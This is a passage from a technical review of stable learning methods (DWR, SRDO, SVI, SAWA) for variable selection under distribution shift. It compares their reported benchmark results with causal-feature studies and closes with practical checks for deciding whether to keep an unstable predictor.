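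The researchers drew 10,000 training cases from one environment, ranked the inputs by the size of their weighted coefficients, and trained a new network on the top five. They then measured its error at bias rates of ±1.3, ±1.5, ±2, ±2.5 and ±3. They repeated this for seven training bias rates between 1.5 and 3. They also compared DWR and SRDO with eight other ways to rank inputs, including correlation with the outcome, random forests and the lasso.

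DWR and SRDO ranked the stable variables highest overall, and the networks trained on their selections had the lowest mean errors and standard deviations. Selection became harder for all methods as the training bias increased. When the outcome included the random network and the bias was strong, DWR failed to find the stable set, while SRDO did much better. Xu and colleagues plot the errors without giving exact values.

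Every method in this test received the true number of stable variables, five, which an analyst would not know. Because each method selected exactly five, every mistake replaced a stable variable with an unstable one, and no method could select too many or too few. The test is good evidence that the weights rank the variables correctly, but it doesn't test a rule for deciding how many to select.

The bias rates are also hard to compare between papers. Xu and colleagues use an exponent of −10D instead of −5D, so their rate of 2.5 is equivalent to 6.25 with −5D.

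### When weighting alone makes predictions worse

Weighting can improve prediction without variable selection if the stable variables are only weakly correlated. Kuang and colleagues gave neighboring stable variables a correlation of about 0.24 before sample selection and left the other pairs uncorrelated. With 2,000 training cases, ten inputs and r = 2, DWR had a mean error of 0.476, compared with 0.568 for least squares. The standard deviation of the error was 0.008 for DWR and 0.144 for least squares. The lasso did no better than least squares, with a mean error of 0.571.

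DWR's benefit came from the environments that reversed the training bias. With a training bias rate of 1.7, DWR did worse than least squares when the test rate was above 1.3, because V was still a useful substitute for the missing product. DWR did much better when the test rate was below −1.3.

DWR's advantage in estimating coefficients nearly disappeared when the number of inputs rose from ten to 40. At r = 1.5 and 2,000 cases, the total error in the coefficients of the unstable variables with ten inputs was 0.052 for DWR and 0.243 for least squares. With 40 inputs, the totals were 0.606 and 0.661. This increase in inputs raises the number of covariances DWR has to remove from 45 to 780. DWR still predicted better than least squares with 40 inputs, with a mean error of 0.490 compared with 0.532.

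Yu and colleagues tested a harder case in 2022. They set the correlation between every pair of stable variables to 0.9 before selection, kept the correlations among the unstable variables at 0.1, and biased a tenth of the inputs. They trained each method on ten datasets and averaged the results. The table shows the scores at r = 2.5.

| Method | Mean error, 1,000 cases | Standard deviation, 1,000 cases | Maximum error, 1,000 cases | Mean error, 2,000 cases |
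|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.435 | 0.084 | 0.572 | 0.428 |
| Stochastic gates without weights | 0.498 | 0.133 | 0.694 | 0.471 |
| DWR | 0.586 | 0.043 | 0.676 | 0.421 |
| SRDO | 0.601 | 0.040 | 0.698 | 0.433 |
| SVI, one round | 0.374 | 0.023 | 0.413 | 0.380 |
| SVI | 0.356 | 0.020 | 0.415 | 0.357 |

With 1,000 cases, both weighting methods did worse than ordinary least squares. Their standard deviations were about half as large, but their maximum errors were higher, so choosing by standard deviation alone would have meant choosing a worse model. DWR probably did worse because its effective sample size fell. If it fell to a tenth of the sample, 1,000 cases would be equivalent to about 100. SVI kept a much larger effective sample. With 2,000 cases, DWR caught up with least squares.

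Selection with the gates alone also failed, with a mean error of 0.498. One-round SVI combines the gates with the same kind of weights as DWR, but uses the weights only for selection, not for the final fit. Its mean error was 0.374, compared with 0.586 for DWR. This result is the best experimental support for separating selection from the final fit, because the weights were too noisy for prediction but still good enough for choosing variables.

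The later rounds of SVI lowered the mean error to 0.356, so about three quarters of SVI's advantage over least squares came from the first round. The noise in Y has a standard deviation of 0.3, so no model could be expected to score below 0.3.

SVI's advantage over least squares grew with the bias. With 1,500 cases, SVI's mean error was 0.345 at r = 2 and 0.330 at r = 3, while least squares' error rose from 0.374 to 0.443.

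### Nonlinear outcomes

For the nonlinear tests, Yu and colleagues generated the outcome with a large random network and fitted smaller ones. The next table gives their results with 25,000 training cases and a noise standard deviation of 0.1.

| Method | Mean error at r = 1.8 | Mean error at r = 2.2 | Maximum error at r = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.188 | 0.498 | 0.901 |
| SRDO | 0.200 | 0.469 | 0.717 |
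| Stochastic gates without weights | 0.150 | 0.208 | 0.308 |
| NonlinearSVI | 0.132 | 0.126 | 0.129 |

Weighting alone again helped little or not at all, but selection alone now helped a great deal. This may be because even a small network can represent much of the true relation, so V adds less to the fit and a penalty removes it more easily. NonlinearSVI still did better than the gates alone, and its error was almost the same in every environment.

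Small differences in these scores mean little. At r = 2, the plain network's mean error rose from 0.221 with 15,000 cases to 0.262 with 20,000, although more data should not make a model worse. SRDO appears twice with the same settings, with mean errors of 0.231 and 0.236. Variation of this size cannot explain the gap between NonlinearSVI and the plain network, at least at r = 2.2.

### The 2025 tests

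Yu and colleagues ran new linear tests in 2025 for their paper on SAWA, the method that averages several sets of weights. They biased a fifth of the inputs instead of a tenth. In the setting SVI was designed for, with strong correlation only among the stable variables, SVI now had only a small advantage over least squares. With 1,000 cases and r = 2.1, its mean error was 0.376, compared with 0.393 for least squares and 0.600 for DWR.

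More data did not help SVI in this setting. With 15,000 cases, its mean error was 0.409, compared with 0.382 for least squares. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the chance of selecting the right variables approaches 1 as the sample grows. The version of SVI that uses SRDO's weights did better, at 0.353.

DWR's results in the same test show that more accurate coefficients do not guarantee better predictions. With 15,000 cases, DWR had a total coefficient error of 0.614, compared with 0.765 for least squares, but its mean prediction error was slightly higher than that of least squares, at 0.391. The coefficient error is measured against the coefficients in the linear part of f(S), which are not necessarily the best for prediction when a model omits the product term.

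The 2025 paper also tested data in which the unstable variables are strongly correlated, which violates an assumption of SVI. Every pair of stable variables and every pair of unstable variables had a correlation of 0.7 before selection. The table gives the mean errors.

| Method | 1,000 cases, r = 2.1 | 1,000 cases, r = 2.5 | 2,000 cases, r = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.532 | 0.602 | 0.602 |
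| DWR | 0.519 | 0.861 | 0.682 |
| SRDO | 0.460 | 0.488 | 0.496 |
| SRDO with averaged weights | 0.455 | 0.465 | 0.488 |
| SVI | 0.518 | 0.706 | 0.458 |
| SVI with averaged weights | 0.456 | 0.653 | 0.439 |

With 1,000 cases and r = 2.5, SVI did worse than least squares and had a higher maximum error (0.991 compared with 0.860). SVI starts from DWR's weights, which gave the worst predictions in this setting, so its first selection probably contained mistakes that later rounds did not correct. With 2,000 cases, SVI's error fell to 0.458 and its maximum error to 0.543, compared with a maximum of 0.877 for least squares.

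SRDO was much less sensitive to the change in sample size, although it was the worst method with 1,000 cases in the 2022 table. The ranking of the methods thus depends heavily on the correlations among the inputs and the number of cases. An analyst with about 1,000 cases cannot assume that SVI will do better than ordinary regression.

Averaging the weights lowered the mean error of both methods in all three columns, but SVI still performed poorly in the middle one. The paper also reports results for two general methods for shifted data. One trains a model, gives more weight to the cases with large errors and trains again. The other fits the model to the worst distribution within a set distance of the training data. With 1,000 cases and r = 2.5, their mean errors were 0.570 and 0.599, so neither improved much on least squares.

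For nonlinear outcomes, the 2025 paper's scores for the plain network, the gates, SRDO and NonlinearSVI are identical to those in the 2022 paper. It appears to reuse the earlier results, so these scores are not a second test of those methods. Only the scores for SAWA and the two general methods are new. At r = 2.2, averaging the weights lowered SRDO's mean error from 0.469 to 0.201 without any variable selection. NonlinearSVI's error fell only from 0.126 to 0.121.

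### Tests on real data

With real data, researchers usually create environments by splitting a dataset on a recorded variable. The papers report most of the results below only as plots.

**House prices.** Yu and colleagues used house sales in King County in the United States. They split the houses into six construction periods of about two decades each, trained on those built between 1900 and 1919, and tested on the other five periods. In their 2022 paper, SVI and its one-round version predicted better than the other methods in four of the five test periods. The advantage was larger for newer houses, which were further in time from the training data. In the 2025 paper, averaging the weights helped in most cases.

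**Census income.** Yu and colleagues predicted whether adults earned more than $50,000 a year. They formed ten groups by race and sex, trained on white women and tested on the other nine groups. The methods performed similarly on the four other groups of women. Every method did worse on the five groups of men, but SVI's performance fell least. Running SVI for repeated rounds was only slightly better than running a single round.

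In 2025, Yu and colleagues used a larger US census survey with five yes-or-no outcomes: employment, income, moving home, public health insurance and travel time to work. They trained on either Alabama or South Carolina and tested on the other 49 states. Averaging the weights improved every weighting method on all five tasks.

Kuang and colleagues predicted the concentration of particles in the air from temperature, humidity, pressure and wind, training on one state and testing on ten, including the training state. DWR did worse than the other methods in states whose average weather was close to the training state's, and better in states where it was very different. It was also worse under small shifts in the simulations. However, the researchers measured the difference between states only by the inputs' averages. In the running example, that difference would be zero, because the reversal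 does not change any input's average.

These tests show how the methods handle some differences between real groups, but they don't establish that the differences are covariate shift. The variable that defines the split causes a problem whether or not it is an input. If the house-price model includes the year of construction as an input, houses built after 1919 have values that never occurred in training, so the training data do not cover the test inputs. If the model excludes the year but the year affects the price of otherwise similar houses, P(Y|X) differs between periods.

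In the income data, a model trained only on women cannot learn the effect of sex. If men and women with the same recorded education, job and hours have different chances of earning more than $50,000, then P(Y|X) differs between the two groups when X excludes sex. This could explain part of the drop in all methods' performance among men. States can also differ in ways the inputs do not record, such as rules for public health insurance or local sources of air pollution.

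A better score on such data is still useful to an analyst who expects the same kind of change. But it can't show that the method succeeded by finding the minimal stable variable set, because that set is unknown for real data and the method's theory assumes a fixed P(Y|X).

A test with colored images has a similar difficulty. Yu and colleagues (2025) sorted handwritten digits into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9, and changed the label in 25% of cases. Each image also had a color that matched its class in 75% of training cases but only 50%, 30% or 10% of test cases. If the color follows the class before the label changes, the shift is pure covariate shift, because the color adds no information about the label beyond what the digit provides. If the color follows the changed label, P(Y|X) shifts as well. Among images whose digit and color both indicate the second class, the share with that label would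 fall from 90% in training to 25% in the most extreme test environment. Averaging the weights reduced the errors here too.

### Creating a shift in one's own data

An analyst can avoid the uncertainty about P(Y|X) by applying the simulator's selection step to real held-out cases. This works even if nobody knows the formula for Y, as long as the selection depends only on the inputs.

In the running example, suppose the analyst holds out 1,000 training cases. V disagrees with S1·S2 in about 100 of them. Keeping all of these and one in 81 of the others leaves about 111 cases, and V agrees with the product in only 10% of them. This subsample recreates the reversed environment, and the error of the regression that includes V rises to about 2.92 on it.

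With real data, the analyst does not know which pattern to reverse. A practical choice is to imitate D, replacing f(S) with the retrained model's prediction and V with a discarded variable rescaled to match that prediction. The analyst must fit the model on cases outside the held-out data, because fitting it to the held-out outcomes would make the selection depend on Y. Repeating the test for each discarded variable gives a set of environments from which to compute the mean, standard deviation and maximum of the error.

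This test cannot cover combinations of inputs that are missing from the data, and a strong reversal leaves few cases to test on. It also cannot reveal a future change in P(Y|X). To detect a change, the analyst needs outcomes from another environment and can then compare the average outcome in the two environments among cases with nearly the same inputs. A difference larger than chance would explain is a sign that P(Y|X) has changed.

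### How the researchers tuned the methods

In both papers, Yu and colleagues tuned the methods only on data from the training environment. A method that needs reversed data for tuning would be little use to someone who doesn't have any.

SVI may have scored lower than it could have with better settings, because tuning on unweighted validation data can favor settings that keep V. This might also explain why it did worse with 15,000 cases, since it is easier to detect that V lowers the error in the training environment with a larger validation sample. The papers don't test this explanation.

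Kuang and colleagues were less strict in the air-quality test. They trained on one state but tuned the settings on four, all of which were also among the ten test states. The tuning could therefore use differences between states that an analyst with a single dataset would not see. The results in those four states are also weaker evidence than those in the other six.

### Who ran the tests

Peng Cui is an author of all four papers, and Han Yu is the first author of the 2022 and 2025 papers. The researchers who developed the methods also chose the simulated correlations, the competing methods and the ranges of settings. In 2022, Yu and colleagues deliberately made the stable variables strongly correlated, a condition under which DWR is weak and SVI should help most.

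The 2025 results are more credible in one respect, because they include a clear failure of a method from the same group. The method failed when the researchers made the unstable variables strongly correlated too, a condition the 2022 simulations left out. Before relying on these rankings, an analyst should therefore run the simulator with the sample size, number of inputs and correlations of their own data, and include ordinary least squares in the comparison.

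## Checking whether the discarded variables were worth keeping

The main objection to selecting stable variables is that an unstable variable still carries information. V predicts the missing product S1·S2 well in training, and it still helps after a shift that only slightly weakens this relationship. Dropping V avoids worse predictions in some environments but also gives up the improvement it would bring in others.

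### How far the correlation can fall

The error formula from the search for invariant subsets, 1 + b² − 2bc, shows how large a shift must be before V does harm. Here c is the correlation between V and S1·S2 in the test environment, and V's coefficient b is 0.8, so the error is

1 + 0.64 − 1.6c

Without V, the error is 1. The model with V is therefore better as long as c stays above 0.4, that is, when V agrees with the product in more than 70% of cases. The last column of the table averages the two models' predictions, which halves V's coefficient.

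| V's agreement with S1·S2 | c | Error with V | Error without V | Error of the averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (as in training) | 0.8 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.64 | 1 | 1.16 |
| 10% (full reversal) | −0.8 | 2.92 | 1 | 1.80 |

Dropping V raises the loss by 0.64 if nothing changes, while keeping it raises the loss by 1.92 after a full reversal. The averaged prediction keeps three quarters of V's benefit if nothing changes and raises the loss by only 0.80 after the reversal.

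The break-even point is half the training correlation, and a similar rule holds for other least-squares models. Let r be the error of the model without V (the outcome minus the prediction), and let d be the amount by which adding V changes the prediction. The mean squared error with V is then

E[(r − d)²] = E[r²] − 2·E[r·d] + E[d²]

V lowers the error if E[r·d]/E[d²] is greater than one half. This ratio is the slope from regressing r on d without a constant. It is exactly 1 in the training data, so V remains useful until the slope falls to one half.

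The objection doesn't apply if the final model can represent the product, because a flexible model on S1 and S2 has no error for V to reduce. It is stronger when a stable variable such as S2 was not recorded. A flexible model on S1 and V then has an error of 3.28 − 3.2c, compared with 2 for S1 alone. The two errors are again equal at c = 0.4, but dropping V now raises the error by 1.28 if nothing changes.

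### Causal features against all features

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested whether leaving out non-causal features helps in practice, using 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen of the tasks came from TableShift, a collection introduced in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. Each task has cases from several environments, so a model can be trained in some and tested in others.

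Nastl and Hardt classified the features by hand, using published research, information from government institutions and the advice of a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is unlikely to affect it. Their wider "arguably causal" group also included features whose effect on the outcome is plausible but uncertain, and features that may both affect the outcome and be affected by it. In some tasks they also identified anti-causal features, which are effects of the outcome.

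In the diabetes task, for example, the causal features were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity was only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can lead to weight gain. High blood pressure was anti-causal.

For each set of features, they trained boosted trees, neural networks and several methods designed for shifted data. They tried 50 settings per method and chose the best model by accuracy on validation data from the training environments. In all 16 tasks, the models with all features were more accurate than those with only causal features, both inside and outside the training environments. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy between environments. The arguably causal set did better than the causal one, and adding anti-causal features to the causal set improved accuracy in new environments.

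Methods that search for invariant relations did no better than ordinary models trained on the causal or arguably causal features. The conclusions also held when Nastl and Hardt moved single features from one group to another. They argue that data like these rarely meet the assumptions of the theory, which they don't claim to refute. They also argue that supporters of causal methods should now produce real datasets on which the methods succeed.

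The result is strong evidence against keeping only the features that an expert can confidently call causes. It is weaker evidence against using a learned stable set, because the two sets can differ greatly. The causal set had only 4 of 23 features in the income task and 5 of 7,491 in the task of predicting deaths in hospital, so it probably left out much of the information that determines the outcome. Effects of the outcome also usually belong to the minimal stable variable set, so they should improve predictions under covariate shift.

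Under covariate shift, the full set of inputs is stable too, so discarding variables does little to improve a flexible model trained on plenty of data. This fits what Nastl and Hardt found.

Nastl and Hardt's test also does not address the worst case. The guarantee for invariant sets concerns the most harmful shift, and the 16 naturally occurring shifts may include nothing close to it. Their simulations confirm that causal features predict best only after a strong shift. This is a fair defense of the theory, but it doesn't help an analyst who expects shifts like those in the benchmark, where using all features gave better predictions.

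### Whether real shifts make the discarded variables unreliable

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, offer a different explanation. They took the three datasets where models using all features had the largest advantage, and examined how much each feature's relation to the outcome differed between environments. Many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had called causal, such as place of birth and race in the income data, were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most, while for many non-causal features it changed little or not at all. The models using all features could therefore rely on non-causal features that happened to be stable.

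Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the causal labels were wrong or that unmeasured variables affected both the features and the outcome, but a score for each feature alone can't show this. In the running example, the mean of Y given S1 is S1 when S2 is equally likely to be positive or negative, but 1.5·S1 + 0.5 when S2 is positive in 75% of cases. S1's relation to Y would then appear unstable, although S1 is a cause of Y and the formula for Y has not changed.

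They also simulated an outcome that depends on one causal feature and several non-causal ones, and multiplied the effect of the non-causal ones by a number s. They trained the models with s = 1 and tested them only at s = 1 and s = −1. The model with all features predicted better at s = 1, and the causal model predicted better at s = −1. If the non-causal features have mean zero and are independent of the causal one, the rule about the slope implies that the two models break even at s = 0.5.

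The kind of shift matters as much as its strength. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 86,000 model configurations on five tabular datasets with seven kinds of natural shift across places, times and population groups. They found that changes in P(Y|X) were the most common. Models became significantly worse in 169 pairs of training and target environments, and in 80% of these they attribute the loss mainly to changes in P(Y|X). A revised version, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, extends the tests to methods for imbalanced data and for worst-case training, with 60,000 configurations.

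The 80% applies only to pairs with a significant loss, so it does not mean that P(Y|X) changes in 80% of all shifts. The result is still a serious problem for stable learning, whose theory assumes that P(Y|X) stays fixed. Peng Cui, who helped develop stable learning, also helped produce this result.

Liu and colleagues expect P(Y|X) to change when important factors are unobserved, and they do not expect any single model to do well everywhere in that case. In the running example without S2, the stable set and the full set of inputs both contain V and both fail, so Liu and colleagues' finding does not support keeping every input either.

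The kind of shift in the benchmarks helps to explain their results. Liu and colleagues found that performance in training and target environments was correlated only when changes in P(X) dominated, and that existing tabular benchmarks consisted mainly of such changes. In Nastl and Hardt's tasks, the feature sets with higher accuracy in the training environments also had higher accuracy elsewhere, which suggests that the shifts did not seriously disrupt the relations the full models used. Zuo and Wang report a similar argument by Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), who think many benchmarks favor ordinary training because their shifts leave misleading correlations intact.

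### Deciding with a few target outcomes

A few outcomes from the target environment can show whether V still helps. Kostin and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model of skin cancer with two causes and two symptoms. The outcome is the sum of the causes plus noise, and each symptom equals the outcome plus its own noise. All the noise terms have variance 1. In the target environment, one symptom rises by an amount t unrelated to the disease.

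| Inputs | Error in the target environment |
|---|---|
| The two causes | 1 |
| The causes and the unshifted symptom | 1/2 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 |

Using all four inputs, including the shifted symptom, is best as long as the symptom's shift t is below about 1.22 (the square root of 3/2) standard deviations of its noise. Using all four is still better than using the two causes alone until t reaches about 2.45.

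An analyst who doesn't know t can use their procedure:

1. Fit a linear model for each candidate set of inputs on the training data.
2. Fit another model on half of the target cases, using all inputs. Discard the candidates whose predictions differ too much from this model's, and use this model if no candidate is left.
3. On the other half, combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average. Discard those whose predictions are far from the average, and repeat until the selection settles.

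Step 2 protects against a poor set of candidates. Kostin and colleagues prove that the final error is at most a constant factor times the usual bound for a model trained on the target cases alone. The error can be as low as the best candidate's if the other candidates are clearly worse.

In linear causal models, the error of an unstable set grows with the square of the shift's size, so if the shift doubles, rejecting such a set takes about a quarter as many target outcomes. The theory still requires a minimum number of target cases, roughly proportional to the number of inputs. Medium shifts are hardest because they make an unstable set worse without making it easy to detect. In simulations of the skin cancer model, the procedure made noticeable errors at medium shifts with four target outcomes and much smaller errors with eight.

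Kostin and colleagues also tested their procedure on a light tunnel, a physical device with a lamp, polarizing filters and sensors. They trained on three environments with 10,000 measurements each and predicted one sensor's reading after a strong change to the device. The model trained on all inputs in the original environments had the highest error, followed by anchor regression, which guards against shifts of limited strength, and then by invariant causal prediction. The new procedure achieved a low error with few target outcomes. Using every input was therefore the worst choice under this real shift, although the researchers chose a strong one.

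In a second test, on the activity of ten genes, invariant causal prediction accepted no set, so the researchers used all 512 subsets of the nine input genes as candidates. For both tests, they estimated two constants in the procedure from the target cases, a shortcut that their proof does not cover.

Knowing the causal structure may not reduce the number of candidate subsets much. Kostin and colleagues construct a case where all but one of the inputs are causes of the outcome, only one variable shifts, and the analyst knows both facts. More than half of all subsets must remain candidates, because each could be the best for some size of shift.

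### Letting the test inputs decide

Often the analyst has inputs from the target environment but no outcomes. For this case, Zuo and Wang's Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection works as follows:

1. Fit one model for each candidate set of inputs, using the pooled training data.
2. Summarize the inputs of each training environment by a few numbers, such as standard deviations and correlations.
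3. Measure the error of every model in every training environment.
4. Train a selector, such as a small decision tree, to choose a model from the summary. The aim is the lowest average error across the training environments.
5. In a new environment, compute the same summary from the inputs and predict with the model that the selector chooses. Some versions average several models instead.

Training on all the errors, rather than only on which model came first, keeps the choice between two nearly equal models from having much effect. When there are too many inputs to list every subset, another version gives each input a weight between 0 and 1 in each environment.

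In the earlier example, where X carries information about the unobserved cause C1, adding noise of variance w to X raises the prediction error with X from 1.5 to 1.5 + w/4. The error without X is 2, so X is worth keeping until w reaches 2. At that point the variance of X has risen from 3 to 5, and the analyst can measure this increase without outcome data.

Zuo and Wang simulated this example with three kinds of shift: a change in the mean of C1, noise in C2 and noise in X. The reference setting had 20 training environments for each kind of shift, with 100 cases in each. The table gives the mean squared errors in new environments.

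| Setting | Adaptive selection | Always dropping X | Always keeping X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2.11 | 3.38 | 2.29 |
| 5 cases per environment and very noisy outcomes | 3.96 | 4.08 | 3.34 |
| No shifts in training | 2.42 | 3.83 | 2.42 |

Always dropping X does worst in every row. This result depends on the mix of shifts. A change in the mean of C1 makes X more valuable, while dropping X would look better in a test where the only shift is noise in X. When the training environments contain no shifts, the selector never learns to drop X.

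The main alternative tested is a regression whose coefficients can all change with the summary. It had a lower error than adaptive selection in the reference setting (1.81), but did worse when there were five or more irrelevant inputs or when the training shifts were much weaker than the test shifts.

The method also did reasonably well on real data. Zuo and Wang predicted hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from four weather variables, treating each of 730 days as an environment. Adaptive selection had a mean squared error of 33.78, compared with 35.08 for least squares on all four variables. Invariant causal prediction accepted no set of variables, so it could only predict the mean, with an error of 47.44. The regression with changing coefficients did best, at 30.37.

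In predicting incomes in 51 regions of the US census, adaptive selection had an error of 0.6140 and least squares 0.6165, a difference much smaller than the variation between groups of states. The regression with changing coefficients did about as well (0.6134) with a learned summary, but its error rose to 1.18 with a simple fixed summary, mainly because Alaska's summary was far outside the range of the training states. Adaptive selection's error stayed low with the fixed summary, at 0.6152, because the method can only choose among or shrink relations fitted to the pooled data.

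Adaptive selection fails when different shifts have the same effect on the input distribution, as in the running example without S2. Suppose we add noise of variance 16 to either C1 or X. Either change raises the variance of X from 3 to 19 and leaves its covariance with C2 at −1, so the inputs have the same distribution in both cases.

| Where the noise enters | Error without X | Error with X |
|---|---|---|
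| C1 | 18 | 5.5 |
| X | 2 | 5.5 |

An analyst who knows how likely each change is can still decide whether to drop X. Here, dropping X gives the lower average error only if the noise is more than 78% likely to be in X.

A poor summary causes a similar problem. In the full running example, a selector that relies on means, variances and pairwise correlations can't detect the reversal. It could if it also used the average of V·S1·S2 over the test inputs, which equals c and shows whether V is above the break-even point.

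### Checks before discarding a variable

1. **Measure what the variable adds.** Compare models with and without it on held-out training data. If they are equally good, discarding the variable costs nothing as long as conditions stay the same.
2. **Try a more flexible model on the selected variables.** If the variable's advantage disappears, as V's does once the model includes S1·S2, it was only a substitute for a missing term. If an advantage remains, the variable may be a proxy for something unmeasured, and dropping it has a real cost.
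3. **Find out how the variable's relation to the outcome could change.** Zuo and Wang give laboratory measurements and survey responses as examples of proxies that can become unreliable when measurement or reporting practices change. An analyst can ask whether anyone plans to replace an instrument or reword a question.
4. **Compare past environments.** If outcomes from another environment exist, divide the old model's error there by the error of the best model trained there, as Liu and colleagues do. A large ratio means that the old model has become a poor fit, but not necessarily that P(Y|X) has changed. In the running example, the ratio for linear models is 2.92/0.36, or about 8, under pure covariate shift. Repeating the comparison with flexible models helps to tell the two apart. *WhyShift*, a Python package from Tsinghua University and Columbia University, provides real datasets with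 known types of shift on which to practice.
5. **Use target inputs if they are available.** Under covariate shift, importance weights on held-out training cases give an estimate of each model's error in the target environment. The estimate is unreliable if the effective sample size is small, and wrong if P(Y|X) has changed.
6. **Collect a few target outcomes.** Regress the errors of the model without V on the change in prediction that V causes, and keep V if the slope is above one half. With ten outcomes in the running example, this rule keeps V in 93% of samples if nothing has changed, and almost never after a full reversal. If V's agreement with the product has fallen to 60%, just below the break-even point, the rule still wrongly keeps V in 17% of samples.
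7. **Without any target data, find the break-even shift.** Subsample held-out training cases to weaken V's relation to the outcome step by step, as in the simulated reversals, until the two models are equally good. If a shift of that size seems unlikely, keep V. If it seems likely, drop V. If the analyst can't tell, averaging the two models' predictions limits the loss either way.
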